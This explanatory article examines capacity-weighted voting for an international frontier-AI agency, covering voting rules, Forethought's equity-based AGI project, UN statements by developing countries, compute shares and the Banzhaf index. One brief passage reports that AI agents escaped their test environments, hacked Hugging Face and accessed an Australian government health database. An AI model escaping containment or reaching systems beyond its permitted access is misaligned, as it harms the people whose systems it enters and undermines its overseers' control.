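# Objections from states without frontier AI to voting by AI capacity in an international agency

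## What is capacity-weighted voting, and why is it proposed for an AI agency?

Capacity-weighted voting gives each member state of an international organisation votes in proportion to its capacity in artificial intelligence (AI). The measure of capacity could be a state's compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they perform), its investment in AI, or its financial stake in a shared AI project. The idea comes from a wider debate about whether the world needs an international agency for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which developers train with very large amounts of compute.

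Few states build such models. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to United Nations (UN) figures in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A formula tied to compute would give those two countries most of the votes and leave some 190 other governments to share the rest.

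### What an international AI agency would decide

Most proposals would give an agency some mix of the same jobs, such as setting risk thresholds. A risk threshold is the level of danger, or the amount of training compute, above which a model needs permission or is banned. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, covers thresholds of both kinds.

The agency would also carry out inspections. Developers in several jurisdictions already have to report on their own systems, but self-reporting does not replace outside verification, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to harmonise and monitor national rules. A Secure Chips Agreement would back the agency, treating advanced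 chips somewhat as the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats nuclear weapons.

Some plans go as far as limiting AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty to delay AI far more capable than humans until developers can build it safely. The treaty's executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Finally, an agency might share benefits, such as access to models or part of the profits from them.

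A government's interest in these decisions depends a good deal on whether its own companies train frontier models. A strict limit on training burdens the United States heavily and a country with no frontier developer fairly little, but a limit that is too loose exposes both countries to the risks of the models it allows.

No agency with binding powers over frontier AI exists as of December 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July, but it is a forum for discussion, and Tanner and colleagues note that its mandate currently covers only one more session. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

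China has gone further towards a standing organisation. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, had 38 founding members by November 2026, when China became the first to ratify the founding agreement, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry described WAICO as still being set up, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. In June, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) found that it was still undecided who would pay and who would make decisions. No voting rule appears to have become public since.

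### Three ways to vote

International organisations mostly use one of three voting rules, which Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) compares. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It presents the overview as a rough note and says much of the information came from conversations with language models, so the finer details need checking against each organisation's own rules.

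Under unanimity, which NATO uses, every member must agree. States join readily and comply because they can't be outvoted, but decisions are slow and one member can block them. Under one state, one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, a majority normally decides. Decisions are quick, but states in the minority can lose repeatedly, and powerful states may prefer to stay outside. Under weighted voting, as in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), some members have more votes than others. Powerful states join more readily, but weaker states face a higher risk of exploitation and compliance tends to be lower.

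In the decades after the Second World War, about 20% of intergovernmental organisations used weighted voting, compared with 45% that used majority voting and 35% that used unanimity. Weighted voting had spread after the First World War among commodity organisations, which had narrow functions and an obvious basis for the weights in each member's imports and exports. Most international lenders later adopted it too, commonly weighting votes by members' financial contributions. An AI agency could similarly weight votes by chips or investment, but it is more doubtful that its functions would be narrow enough. A commodity council mostly affects countries that trade in the commodity, whereas a decision to permit a dangerous training run affects people in countries that own no AI chips.

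### Weights, thresholds and power

The IMF is the standard example of weighted voting. Each of its 191 members has a quota that reflects the size of its economy. Every member gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (the IMF's reserve unit) in its quota. A member's share of all the votes is its **voting weight**.

The **decision threshold** is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. In the IMF's Board of Governors this is usually 50%, and 85% for some important matters, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025). A **blocking share** is a share large enough to stop a decision. When the threshold is 85%, any share above 15% can block a proposal, and the United States is the only IMF member with a share that large.

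**Voting power** is a different quantity: how often a member's vote can change the outcome. Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Any two of them can pass it and none can pass it alone, so the member with 2 votes has exactly as much voting power as the other two. Now move two votes, so that the split is 51, 47 and 2. The first member decides everything and the others have no voting power at all, although the second still holds nearly half the votes. (IMF documents can confuse here, because the IMF uses the phrase "voting power" for voting weight.)

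These distinctions explain why a leading AI state would care about its share of the votes even if it had no wish to run the agency. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce agreed rules, and who may change those rules. One option is to require *k* out of *n* votes for any change, with different states holding different numbers of votes. A state with more than *n* − *k* votes could then block a change by itself. If a major state had fewer, the others could combine to throttle the type of chip it mainly uses or force it to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably bargain for a veto in practice, whatever the formal rule.

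Arguments about votes tend to become arguments about **legitimacy**, which has two senses. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules, and in the sociological sense if people and governments believe it has that right. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, since governments may go along with an unjust institution because they need its money, and may distrust a fair one. A state that calls a voting rule unfair is making a normative claim. If enough governments agree and stay away, the institution also has a sociological problem.

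### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most explicit plan for weighted votes in an AI body is probably in Forethought's January 2026 research note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Forethought proposes that a coalition of democracies jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

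The model for capacity-weighted voting is Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964. The United States could have built a communications satellite system alone, but gave up some control for the public-relations benefits of an international one. Members' votes were weighted by their use of the system. Under the interim agreements, an important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could meet without European votes.

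In the AI version votes follow equity, and the founders invest in proportion to the equity they receive:

| Holder | Equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Founding member |
| United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | 15% together | Founding members |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Half split equally by country, half by population |
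| Other buyers | 23% | On sale in stages to countries, companies and individuals; only countries can vote |

The founders are the Five Eyes intelligence partners and four countries essential to the chip supply chain. China could buy in later as a non-founding member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. Countries outside the project stay in good standing if they do no unapproved frontier training and do not attack members. They then receive equity, restricted access to models and the right to trade in AI products. Countries that lose good standing lose all AI-related trade.

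A simple majority settles most questions, which means that the United States settles them. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. They include when to deploy a model, what constraints to put on its values, and whether a given country is in good standing. (The draft treaty in the note's appendix omits the founders' separate consent and asks only for two-thirds of the votes.)

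The nine founders together have 67% of the shares, just above the two-thirds needed to pass a major decision. All other countries combined, even if they bought every share on sale, would have 33%, just too little to block one. If the founders agreed, they could therefore pass any major decision against the wishes of the rest of the world. Other countries' votes would matter only when the founders disagreed.

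Even 33% may be an overestimate. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, which suggests that the reserved 10% would give non-members income but no vote. It would not give them a seat on the board of governors either, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment. If every UN member were in good standing, each would get about 0.026% from the half of the reserve that is split equally. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get a little over 0.9% from both halves.

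Forethought defends these numbers mainly as feasible, arguing that the United States already dominates economically and politically, especially in AI, and that the most likely alternative to an international project is AGI under American control anyway. An American majority makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and speeds up routine decisions, while the two-thirds rules constrain the United States on the highest-stakes decisions. In return for accepting that constraint, the United States would get foreign talent, a more secure supply of chips and partners to share the cost. The other members would get some say over a technology they might otherwise have no say in.

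Forethought calls the group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It says that it is not happy about this, but that there may be no other feasible way to get meaningful international governance of AGI. It also describes the note as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and says it does not plan to continue this line of research.

The plan is an imperfect guide to voting in an AI agency because its purpose is to build AI, not to regulate it, although it would also have a licensing role. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Votes would also depend on money rather than compute, so a rich state with few chips could buy them, and China would have none until it paid, despite its supercomputers.

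### What is on the table

No government appears to have formally proposed votes in proportion to compute. No published design appears to tie votes directly to compute or chips either, though the literature is scattered and an older paper may contain one. The closest ideas are Forethought's equity shares and the brief discussion of unequal votes in the work on hardware guarantees. Governments that complain of exclusion from AI governance are therefore not complaining about this formula, and we have to infer how they would respond to it, though this is often not difficult.

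UN Secretary-General António Guterres came close to the objection to capacity-weighted voting at the launch of WAICO in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The objection goes further, because a state can have a seat and still hold only 0.026% of the vote. Frontier AI can harm people in every country, but votes by capacity would give control of the agency to the states whose developers it is supposed to restrain. The states that only bear the risk could neither pass a rule nor stop one.

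## What have governments without frontier AI asked for?

Governments without frontier AI have asked for a say in the rules, access to the technology, freedom from other countries' rules, and protection from AI's dangers. None appears to have said how an AI agency should weight its members' votes. Some of these requests imply a view on voting by AI capacity. Others don't, because even an agency that Washington controlled could meet them.

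Many of the recent statements date from September 2026, when leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, the Assembly's president, said more delegations had addressed AI than climate change or human rights, as reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

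Recent incidents probably explain some of the interest. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Council meeting, as the Center on International Cooperation notes, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from 11 governments outside China and the Western AI powers. These are only a small share of the 128 governments, so the collection is a better guide to the range of views than to how many governments hold each one.

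### A say in the rules

The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that because AI will affect every state, it "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in shaping the rules for developing and deploying AI.

The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She added that they should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to write, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

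Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to objecting to capacity-weighted voting. He argued that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about those risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted such questions settled in UN forums with universal participation (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

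A request for a say could mean a chance to comment on a draft, a vote, or enough votes to sometimes change the result. Mottley's phrase about an opportunity to shape the rules fits all of these. An agency could give Barbados a token share of the votes and claim to have met the request, though it is hard to imagine Mottley agreeing. Dar's statement is harder to satisfy this way, because it concerns who makes the decision. If votes were proportional to the supercomputer figures, two capitals would hold 90% of them, which looks like the arrangement Dar was rejecting.

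Secretary-General Guterres went further than any of the governments quoted here. Dunya News reports that he compared AI with climate change and said developing nations should have an equal voice on both. The comparison is informative because the UN climate talks take most decisions by consensus, which gives even the smallest state a formal chance to object. But Guterres does not speak for any government, and he may not have meant that developing nations should have an equal vote.

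These complaints draw on a count that a UN advisory body published in 2024. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives and found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, repeats the figure but adds that only seven states had participated. Both numbers can't be right as Mills gives them, since the other 75 members must have taken part in at least one initiative. Seven is probably the number of states that had joined all seven.

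The 118 figure is good evidence that most governments were absent when a fairly small group wrote the early principles. It is weaker evidence about votes, because a state can be missing from an initiative for lack of an invitation, staff or interest, and the count doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The count also predates the UN's own forum on AI governance.

How much those states would gain from a seat depends on the voting rule. If every UN member had one vote, 118 states would hold 61% of the votes, enough for a simple majority but 11 short of two-thirds. The United States alone could outvote all 118 combined if votes were weighted by compute.

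### What the UN forum has provided so far

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance partly addresses the complaint about absence. UN members first agreed to create it in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 members were entitled to attend, and delegations from 163 countries did, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

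The co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, which an abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI could do a lot for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries build capacity instead of only gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
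- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to convene.

The last point concerns a single government convening a discussion, so it is weaker than a rejection of two states controlling decisions. The text is also the co-chairs' summary of a discussion. Governments did not negotiate it line by line, so it commits none of them to anything. And because the Dialogue takes no binding decisions, its powerful members give up little when it treats all members equally.

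Groups of developing countries have taken similar positions, in fairly general terms. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, asked for the UN to be at the core of AI governance. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy on AI is mostly about building African skills, data and infrastructure. The Group of 77, the main caucus of developing countries at the UN, objected to technological monopolies at its 2023 summit in Havana. None of the three appears to have proposed a voting rule for an AI agency. China belongs to BRICS and usually negotiates alongside the Group of 77, so neither group speaks only for states without frontier AI.

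### Access to the technology

Governments without frontier AI have asked for access at least as often as they have asked for a say. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned against letting the digital divide become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, gave a similar warning and backed a proposed fund for capacity-building. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that everyone would share in AI's basic benefits, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

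Governments have agreed fairly easily on access to AI, at least on paper. The General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution without a vote in March 2024. The United States led the resolution, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. It called for safe and trustworthy AI and a narrower digital divide, and urged governments and others to develop regulatory approaches (*General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, Global Issues, 2024). Four months later, a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building passed by consensus with 143 co-sponsors, according to Lingua Sinica.

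A country can have access to AI without having a vote. A company can open a data centre in Dhaka, and a rich country can pay for it, without Bangladesh having any say over frontier AI. Forethought's plan would similarly give countries in good standing income and some access to models, but apparently no votes. A government that cared only about access might find that offer quite attractive.

Both demands apply when an agency decides who gets access. Dar took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Dar feared that the gap between states would grow if a few of them chose the speed and restricted the rest, and that safety could be used to shut countries out of AI, Geo News reports.

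An agency might require a licence for any training run above a certain size. The leading American companies would keep the models they had already trained, while a Pakistani laboratory trying to catch up would have to apply for a licence, and the agency's members would vote on its application. If votes were weighted by compute, the decision would rest with the governments whose companies would face the new competitor. They might refuse for good safety reasons or for commercial ones, and Pakistan would find it hard to tell which. Dar's worry is therefore directly relevant to voting weights, but only if the agency has licensing powers.

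DR Congo and South Africa also pointed to minerals. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, and Lamola linked Africa's role in AI to its mineral resources and to processing more of them on the continent. Neither asked for votes on this basis. But Forethought would give four countries founding seats because they are essential to the chip supply chain, and a cobalt producer could ask why that chain doesn't include mining. Presumably the answer would be that chipmaking equipment is much harder to replace than a mineral, but that would justify the seats by bargaining power rather than fairness.

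### Freedom from outside rules

Some governments want less governance of AI, however votes are allocated. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He said AI could help people wage war but could also transform healthcare, farming and education. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and objected to giving some people the power to limit what everyone else can create.

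India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, made a more moderate claim, that each nation has a right to develop its own models and to deploy AI according to its own goals. That claim is about national choice and does not address India's share of the votes in an agency.

These positions imply preferences about voting, though not always opposition to capacity-weighted voting. A government that wants few international rules benefits from procedures that make rules hard to pass, such as unanimity or a very high decision threshold. It might even benefit from an American veto. The United States told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", so if it could block an agency's decisions, Milei would probably get much of what he wants even if Argentina had no vote.

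A state's voting weight is therefore a poor measure of how satisfied it will be with the results. Argentina could have no voting power and like every decision, while Nigeria could have an equal vote and still be bound by safety rules that a majority of other states had passed. A government in Argentina's position might still care about its voting power, because Washington's policy could change at the next election.

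Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI as a common legal framework. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, so no state would be bound without its consent. Voting weights would therefore matter much less, at least until the convention created a body that could make new rules by majority. However, the United States or China could decline to join, and a convention on frontier AI without them would not cover most of the developers it was meant to govern.

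### Safety

The September demands for safety came largely from a different group of governments. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched the call for testing and oversight that 21 countries and the European Commission backed. Its backers also asked for independent evaluation and common standards, as Jahangir and Hendrix note. The signatories came from Africa, Asia and Australia as well as Europe, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026).

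Mills reports that the United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign. The supporters were therefore asking for restraints that would mainly affect companies in other countries.

Developing countries have raised safety too. Dar's first priority in September was human control over how AI is designed and how fast its capabilities grow. In November Pakistan returned to the Security Council to ask for guardrails against an AI arms race and strict human control of decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). That request concerns military AI, which a civilian agency might have no power over. In the same month Guterres asked for a framework, within a year, to manage AI risks. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express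 Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

A demand for safety is about what the rules contain. If the United States supported strict testing, an agency under American control could require it, probably sooner than an agency in which 193 states had equal votes. Equal votes would not guarantee strict rules either, because states such as Nigeria and Argentina might vote against them.

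Voting weights matter when the leading states disagree with the rest. Suppose the 21 countries propose mandatory testing and the United States opposes it. The 21 would lose under capacity-weighted voting, no matter how many other governments they persuaded. They could win under equal voting, but they would then need the United States to obey a rule it had voted against. The supporters of the Finnish and Norwegian call have an interest in a voting rule between these two that lets them put pressure on the leading states without driving those states out of the agency.

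### The vote of November 2026

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites a UN press release that gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which the full Assembly was due to take up in December.

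The vote was narrower than a contest between the Global South and the AI powers. According to EconoTimes, the draft would confirm the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI and development, and would back the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI. It would not create an agency or limit frontier AI, and nothing in the accounts of it concerns voting weights.

Many of the objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and would prejudge a separate UN process on digital policy. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Paraguay, Switzerland, Japan and Norway also voted against it. Very few countries build frontier AI, so most of the 57 votes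 against the draft must have come from states that don't.

The reasons for supporting or abstaining varied too. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting the rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the scientific panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027. This problem is more basic than voting weight, because a state that can't afford to send experts will struggle to use an equal vote well.

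Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the supporters wanted to build their digital future without the diktat of certain states and corporations. He was describing other governments' motives, and Russia is an unlikely advocate of equality between states because it has a veto in the Security Council. The Stimson Center observes that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

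The outcome depended on the voting rule. Abstentions do not count in such a vote, so the draft passed with the support of 79 states, which were 58% of those voting for or against but only 41% of the UN's members. If the committee had weighted votes by supercomputing power, the American vote alone would have defeated it.

### Middle powers want influence, small states want equality

"Middle power" is usually used loosely to mean a state, other than the United States or China, with considerable economic or diplomatic influence. People disagree about which states qualify. Lists often include Finland, Japan and South Korea, as well as India, Brazil, South Africa and Türkiye, which also speak as developing countries.

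Policy writers mostly advise middle powers to build AI capability together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that as a group they can keep meaningful control over their technology. A memo published through Uppsala University (2026) more specifically proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls AI bridge powers, pool compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models in a multinational partnership. The memo describes risks in the two alternatives. Adopting foreign frontier AI would make these economies dependent on states that could restrict the service, withhold the best capabilities or steal their data. Limiting adoption would risk leaving them behind economically and militarily, perhaps for good.

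These proposals come from researchers and are not government policy, but some ministers have said similar things. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London* that Europe's freedom in the age of AI would depend on "Capacity. Competition. Control." She described European confidence as a matter of capability, meaning Europe's ability to choose for itself. Finland thus wants both international control of frontier models and more computing power for Europe.

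A government with that strategy does not have to oppose capacity-weighted voting in principle. It may object to the current numbers, because it has few chips now, but expect to have more later. If the partnership in the Uppsala memo succeeded, its members would gain votes under a compute formula with every data centre they built. They would need a decision threshold high enough that the United States could not win alone, and a rule that let them combine their votes.

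Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and will not become a leading AI power by pooling resources with its neighbours. Any formula based on capacity, even one with generous thresholds, gives it almost no voting power, so its best argument is that states are equal regardless of what they own. Mottley's appeal to every state fits that position better than a call for "influence for countries like ours", which would suit Finland but not help Barbados.

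Middle powers also have alternatives to an agency in which states have equal votes. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed the Assembly to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched with other governments to write principles and a code of conduct. At this year's G7 summit, France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Such invitations, which most small states never receive, give larger developing countries some influence without changing anyone's formal vote.

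The division is not absolute. Barbados, Kenya, India, Brazil, Canada, Australia and the EU signed a declaration in September on multilateralism and UN reform, though it was not specifically about AI. Governments can also support equality in one forum while seeking influence in another. Pakistan has backed universal UN forums and became a founding member of China's WAICO, whose voting rule is unknown.

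### Who would gain from which rule

Dissatisfied governments might easily agree to reject votes by compute. They would then have to choose a replacement, and their interests would diverge.

| Voting rule | Who gains most | Who has most reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Small states | The United States, China and India |
| Votes by population | India and China, then other large developing countries | Small states and the United States |
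| Votes by compute | The United States, then China | States with few or no AI chips |
| Votes by financial stake | Rich states, including those with few chips | Poor states, whatever their size |
| Unanimity | Any state that wants fewer rules | States that want strict rules soon |

Developing countries split most sharply over whether votes should be equal or weighted by population. Under one state, one vote, each of the UN's 193 members has about 0.5% of the votes. Weighting by population would raise India's share to about 18%, some 35 times as much, and cut Barbados's to about 0.003%.

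A state has a larger share of the votes under voting by population than under equal voting if its population is above the average for UN members, which is about 43 million. Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh, DR Congo, Türkiye and South Africa are all above that average, some of them far above it, and Argentina is just over. Of the nine governments whose demands appear most often in the September record, only Barbados is clearly below. But only about 35 states are above the average, so an assembly with equal votes would be unlikely to choose population as the basis for votes in its successor.

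India therefore has a strong potential claim to more weight, on the principle that people, rather than states, matter equally. It does not seem to have made this claim about AI. Voting by population would also be an awkward remedy for domination by the two leading powers because, of the two, it would substantially reduce only the American share. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so its share of votes would be a small fraction of what it would get under a compute formula. China's share would be roughly the same under either system, since it has about 17% of the world's people and 15% of its supercomputing power.

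Middle powers such as Finland and Norway would do badly if votes were allocated by population, and only moderately well if every state had an equal vote, which would give them the same weight as Barbados. Allocating votes by financial stake could suit them better. Norway has few AI chips but a large sovereign wealth fund, so it could buy a bigger share of the votes than its size or computing power would give it. DR Congo could not do this, even though its government and Norway's could both truthfully tell the UN that they wanted a greater say.

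## Would capacity-weighted votes put the United States and China in control?

Capacity-weighted votes would probably put only the United States in control. On current figures, it would settle most questions alone, and China, like Barbados, would have no voting power under ordinary majority rules.

The idea of a duopoly comes from the AI industry, where it is roughly accurate. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but two nations largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say over the technology. But under simple majority voting, a member with 75% of the votes decides every question alone, so a member with 15% can pass nothing that the larger member opposes.

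### Shares of compute and investment

The 75% to 15% split used so far matches that in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, dates the split to May 2025. The dataset behind it covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, according to the online dashboard *US vs China*. The dataset probably also undercounts China. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

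Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, meant to cover all AI chips instead of a sample of large systems. It uses customs records and domestic production data to work out where chips have gone. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

The American lead is still growing. The United States acquired 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. (The report wrongly places Epoch at the University of Washington, so figures that appear only there deserve some caution.)

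Private investment is more lopsided. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford figures quoted in *US vs China*. The comparison overstates the gap in total spending because it leaves out government money, which is substantial in China. Still, a formula based on private investment would give China only about 4% of the votes, even if no other country had invested anything.

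| What the formula counts | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | Spring 2025 |
| Computing power, by where the chips went | 72% | About 10% | Since 2022 |
| Computing power, by who owns the chips | Over 70% (five firms only) | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025 |

China's share also depends on the unit. It reportedly has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but a smaller share of computing power because its chips are weaker. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gives one reason, which is that the United States licenses exports of advanced chips to China and caps their performance. Measured by electrical power, China has around 11% of the compute in Epoch's ownership data, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, about twice its share by calculations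 per second. Chinese negotiators would presumably want to count chips or watts, while American negotiators would want to count calculations.

Weighting votes by the number of data centres would favour the United States even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 there, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But this measure counts a small server hall the same as a very large campus, so it would be a poor basis for governing frontier AI.

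Votes by population would give China more weight than any of these measures except the number of chips. A compute formula is therefore a poor deal for China, which makes it harder to see the formula as something two AI powers would impose on everyone else.

### Chips in a country and chips its firms own

An agency would have to decide whether a chip counts for the country it sits in or for the country of the company that owns it. The choice matters little for the United States, which has around 70% of the world's AI computing power either way. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about a quarter, roughly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

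Whether votes follow the location of chips or their ownership matters a great deal to countries that host other people's data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American firms fairly often build abroad. One of the largest projects in Epoch AI's 2025 data is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with several American companies. The votes for that campus would go to the United Arab Emirates if they were allocated by location, but many might go to the United States if they were allocated by ownership. Saudi Arabia, India, France and South Korea also had very large projects planned, so they would need to examine who was going to own the chips before taking a position.

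The official ownership figure for China leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch AI says American export controls generally permit such rentals. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from a firm based in Singapore, China, Malaysia and Singapore could each argue that the chips are theirs.

The other source is smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (Researchers use the H100, a common AI chip, as a unit of computing power.) The central estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. Counting these chips would raise China's share by ownership from 5% to perhaps 7 or 8%, but Beijing would have to declare them to get the extra votes.

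Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that neither the activities of firms headquartered in a country nor the activities that take place on its territory establish government control by themselves. The two measures can also give very different results. Swiss-based companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four on its territory.

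Under capacity-weighted voting, the US government would cast votes for chips that belong to Google, and Google might disagree with how it voted. Even "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support to further their national interests, mostly belong to companies, according to Epoch AI. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

For an agency that inspects data centres, location is probably the better measure, because a government can send inspectors into a building on its territory or cut off its electricity. Ownership fits better if the agency mainly regulates companies. Each state would probably favour whichever measure gave it more votes.

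### How the Banzhaf index works

The Banzhaf index is one of the most common measures of voting power. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Choose a member and list every possible combination of the other members voting yes.
2. Find the combinations that fail without the chosen member and pass with it. Each of these is a swing.
3. Divide the number of swings by the number of combinations. This gives the chance that the member is decisive if all combinations are equally likely.
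4. To compare members, divide each member's swings by the total for all members. The resulting shares add up to 100%.

In the earlier example of members with 49, 49 and 2 votes, the two larger members can vote in four combinations. The smallest member's 2 votes decide the result in the two combinations where the larger members disagree. Each larger member's votes also decide the result in two of the four combinations of the other members' votes, so all three members have a third of the power.

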